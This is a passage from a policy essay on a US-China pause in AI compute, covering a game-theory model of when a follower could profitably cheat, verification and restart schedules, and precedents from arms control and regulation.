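A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. Gan assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts later has more chips and catches up faster. It needs 8.61 months if it starts at month 12, and 5.74 if it starts at month 24. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to either country, even though the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

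At the start, a 32 percent chance of catching the follower in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. But a follower that cheated would still have a 68 percent chance of success, and few governments would trust their security to a system that fails that often. Reducing the chance of success to 10 percent would take about 0.19 detections a month at the start, more than three times the rate either country in the example would pay for.

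### What month 18.9 depends on

Gan stresses that the date comes from chosen inputs and isn't an estimate of how long a treaty would last.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart after detecting a breach | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
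| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |
| The leader would win 60 percent of the control in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
| Both countries also verify that they are doing the same safety research | 25.5 |

The values behind these results are invented. Gan says no evidence guides the figures for survival and control. The monitoring cost covers only resources, not the harm a country might suffer by revealing its secrets. The game also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the same model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first, so the cheating wouldn't be decisive if only the final result mattered.

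The scenario from which Gan takes the pace of AI progress puts the chance that full-speed development causes a catastrophe higher, at 75 percent. If governments believed this, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to a breach by racing, so its threat to race would not be credible. After about six months of safety research, the risk from racing would be low enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation would be worthwhile from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

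The growth of compute matters most here, because a compute pause is meant to stop it. If governments also halted deliveries of new chips, the follower would need at least 12 months to catch up whenever it began to cheat, and the agreement would have no deadline of this kind. However, better algorithms have much the same effect as more chips. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability, nearly as fast as the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Gan assumes. Governments would therefore have to slow research on algorithms as well, though a shortage of chips for experiments would already slow it somewhat.

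Switching chips off would also handicap a cheater. Gan has a simpler formula that ignores growth:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ 0.106

Here *u* is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, and 0.106 is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. With all its chips, the follower has a *u* of about 4.4 and needs 16 months. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so the follower would need 25 months with a tenth of its chips and 36 months with a hundredth. A government could remove this handicap by turning all the chips back on, but that would be hard to hide.

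Researchers disagree about whether a deal is possible. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Gan agrees that both would gain, but finds that racing remains a stable outcome even with monitoring, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten throttling to get both countries to agree. The pause in Gan's model freezes the gap between the countries. If the follower expects this to leave it with much less than half the control, it loses its reason to cooperate within a few months, as the 60 percent case in the table shows.

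### Starting early or after a shock

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a much slower scenario, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. The pause starts in 2035 and lasts until 2040, giving them six years beforehand to count chips, audit data centres and open up research.

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a long explainer for the general public, combines verification methods in a short scenario that begins after a warning shot, a frightening incident that falls short of a catastrophe. It starts from the premise that one country's slowdown wouldn't work alone. A warning shot could supply the political will that is missing now, but it could also come before anyone had designed a device or trained an inspector.

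The order of work depends on how much notice governments have. With six years' notice, they can build the checks first and pause once they trust them. In an emergency, they would have to switch the chips off first, using utilities' records and hastily assembled inspectors, and build everything else while the chips are off. Scher and colleagues prefer the slower order, with confidence-building and transparency before restrictions. That early work is also what governments would most need to have ready in an emergency.

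### How the pause should end

Governments could end the pause on a fixed date or when certain conditions hold. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their agreement's restrictions when alignment research has a years-long record of success, experts agree that its methods work, strong controls on misuse exist, and a globally monitored project can proceed with caution. A two-year pause is too short to build a years-long record, so these conditions would make it much longer.

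Somebody also has to decide whether the conditions hold. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* distinguishes an interim deal from a durable one and asks whether governments can describe the durable deal in enough detail to know when they have reached it. The International Whaling Commission shows what can happen if they can't. In 1982 it voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling and promised to reconsider it by 1990. Its members accepted a scientific method for setting catch limits in 1994 but never agreed on the accompanying inspection rules. The moratorium is still in force, and a few countries hunt whales outside it.

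A pause with a vague ending can also collapse abruptly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no binding agreement and couldn't settle how to verify one. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, which it could hardly have done without preparing during the moratorium.

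Gan's model implies that a firm end date helps, because a secret advance is less attractive if the pause will end before it succeeds. The month 18.9 figure comes from a planned pause of 36 months. In a 24-month pause, a follower that began cheating after about month 16 or 17 would still be behind when everyone restarted. If it began earlier, the leader would have more than seven months to respond, which is enough in the example. The same reasoning applies to any fixed pause of up to about 26 months (18.9 plus 6.89). A cheater could still narrow the gap, and Gan's model doesn't assign a value to that.

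This makes extensions risky. If both countries expected a 24-month pause to run for 30 months, there would be a period when a country could gain by cheating. If both countries verify each other's safety research, the protected length rises to about 31 months, which leaves room for a six-month extension. A sensible treaty might allow one such extension, but only if the inspectorate named the unfinished task and gave a completion date.

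Governments can restart compute in stages. Suppose 5 percent of compute ran during the pause, and the inspectorate let the amount double every two months as long as it found no violation. Compute would rise to 10, 20, 40, 80 and then 100 percent. For it to reach 100 percent by month 24, the first increase would have to come in month 16, when technicians would finish installing devices under the overlapping schedule.

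The first chips to return to use could run existing models for customers, in data centres with slow links between pods. This would restore useful services early and reduce the pressure for a full restart. Licensed training would come last. The early stages would still need close checks, because 1 percent of the world's chips is enough to finish a very large training run within days.

If verification is unfinished when the pause is due to end, governments can restart the sites inspectors can check and leave the others off. They could also station inspectors inside the remaining sites with access to the owners' code, or allow those sites to do only work that can be confined by slow network links. Each of these options is better than choosing between a full restart and an indefinite shutdown. But all of them require that unverified chips stay off by default, and both governments would have to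 accept that rule before they knew whose sites would be late.

### Whether a deadline helps

Deadlines seem to get institutions started. The European group published its code of practice three weeks before developers' duties began, and the US audit board was ready within its 270-day deadline. Without a deadline, committees can keep consulting instead of choosing between imperfect drafts.

People tend to meet deadlines by leaving out the difficult part. The audit board borrowed the profession's own standards, and the American airport agency put screeners to work before it had finished their background checks. In arms control, the omission can last for decades. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a full nuclear test ban differed only on the number of on-site inspections. Moscow would accept three a year and Washington wanted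 seven. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from a distance, and let underground tests continue.

During a compute pause, the pressure to leave out measures would come largely from owners of idle chips. If an accelerator has a five-year useful life, a two-year pause uses up 40 percent of it. Governments would also face customers who had lost their AI services, and each government would worry that another was preparing to restart first. Public opinion might push the other way. josefely cites an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, though people might answer differently after a year without it.

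A regulator can resist such pressure. Japan's nuclear authority overran its planned review time while nearly every reactor in the country stood idle, and it could do so because the reactors stayed off until it approved them. The rule for what happens at a deadline therefore matters more than the date. If chips restart automatically, owners gain by dragging out inspections, whereas keeping unverified chips off gives owners a strong reason to help inspectors finish, as long as they can challenge a slow regulator in court.

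### What past speeds can show

Of 20 past efforts in weapons inspection, emergency regulation and standard-setting, at least 12 began work within 24 months of the political decision. Only three clearly reached full coverage in that time: the interim nuclear deal with Iran, the baseline inspections under the INF Treaty and American airport screening. New institutions could therefore probably start work during a pause, but most would not reach full coverage before it ended.

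The precedents for setting up institutions are probably too favourable, because institutions that never opened are easy to overlook. Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The treaty still has no inspectorate. A fair sample would include many more such failures, but nobody has a complete list.

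The choice of starting date also makes the fast cases look faster. INF inspectors finished their baseline less than nine months after the treaty was signed, but nearly seven years after talks began, and counted from the start of talks, the INF effort looks like one of the slow cases. A compute pause might begin before the governments had negotiated a draft, and planners would then have to add the time needed to negotiate one.

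Other differences could make the measures faster to build. Many of the institutions that were slow to start were not set up in an emergency, and an executive agreement could avoid the ratifications that delayed the chemical weapons inspectorate. Records for chips are also better than those for South Africa's old nuclear plants were. But the chips may be in thousands of places, far more than any of the fast inspectorates had to visit.

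The precedents are therefore better evidence about particular steps than about the whole timetable. Trained inspectors have visited known sites within months in several countries, under very different conditions, which is good reason to think they could do so again. The precedents are much weaker evidence about devices that two rivals both have to trust. Perhaps the closest case is the single X-ray machine installed at one gate at Votkinsk, which took almost 21 months to start working.
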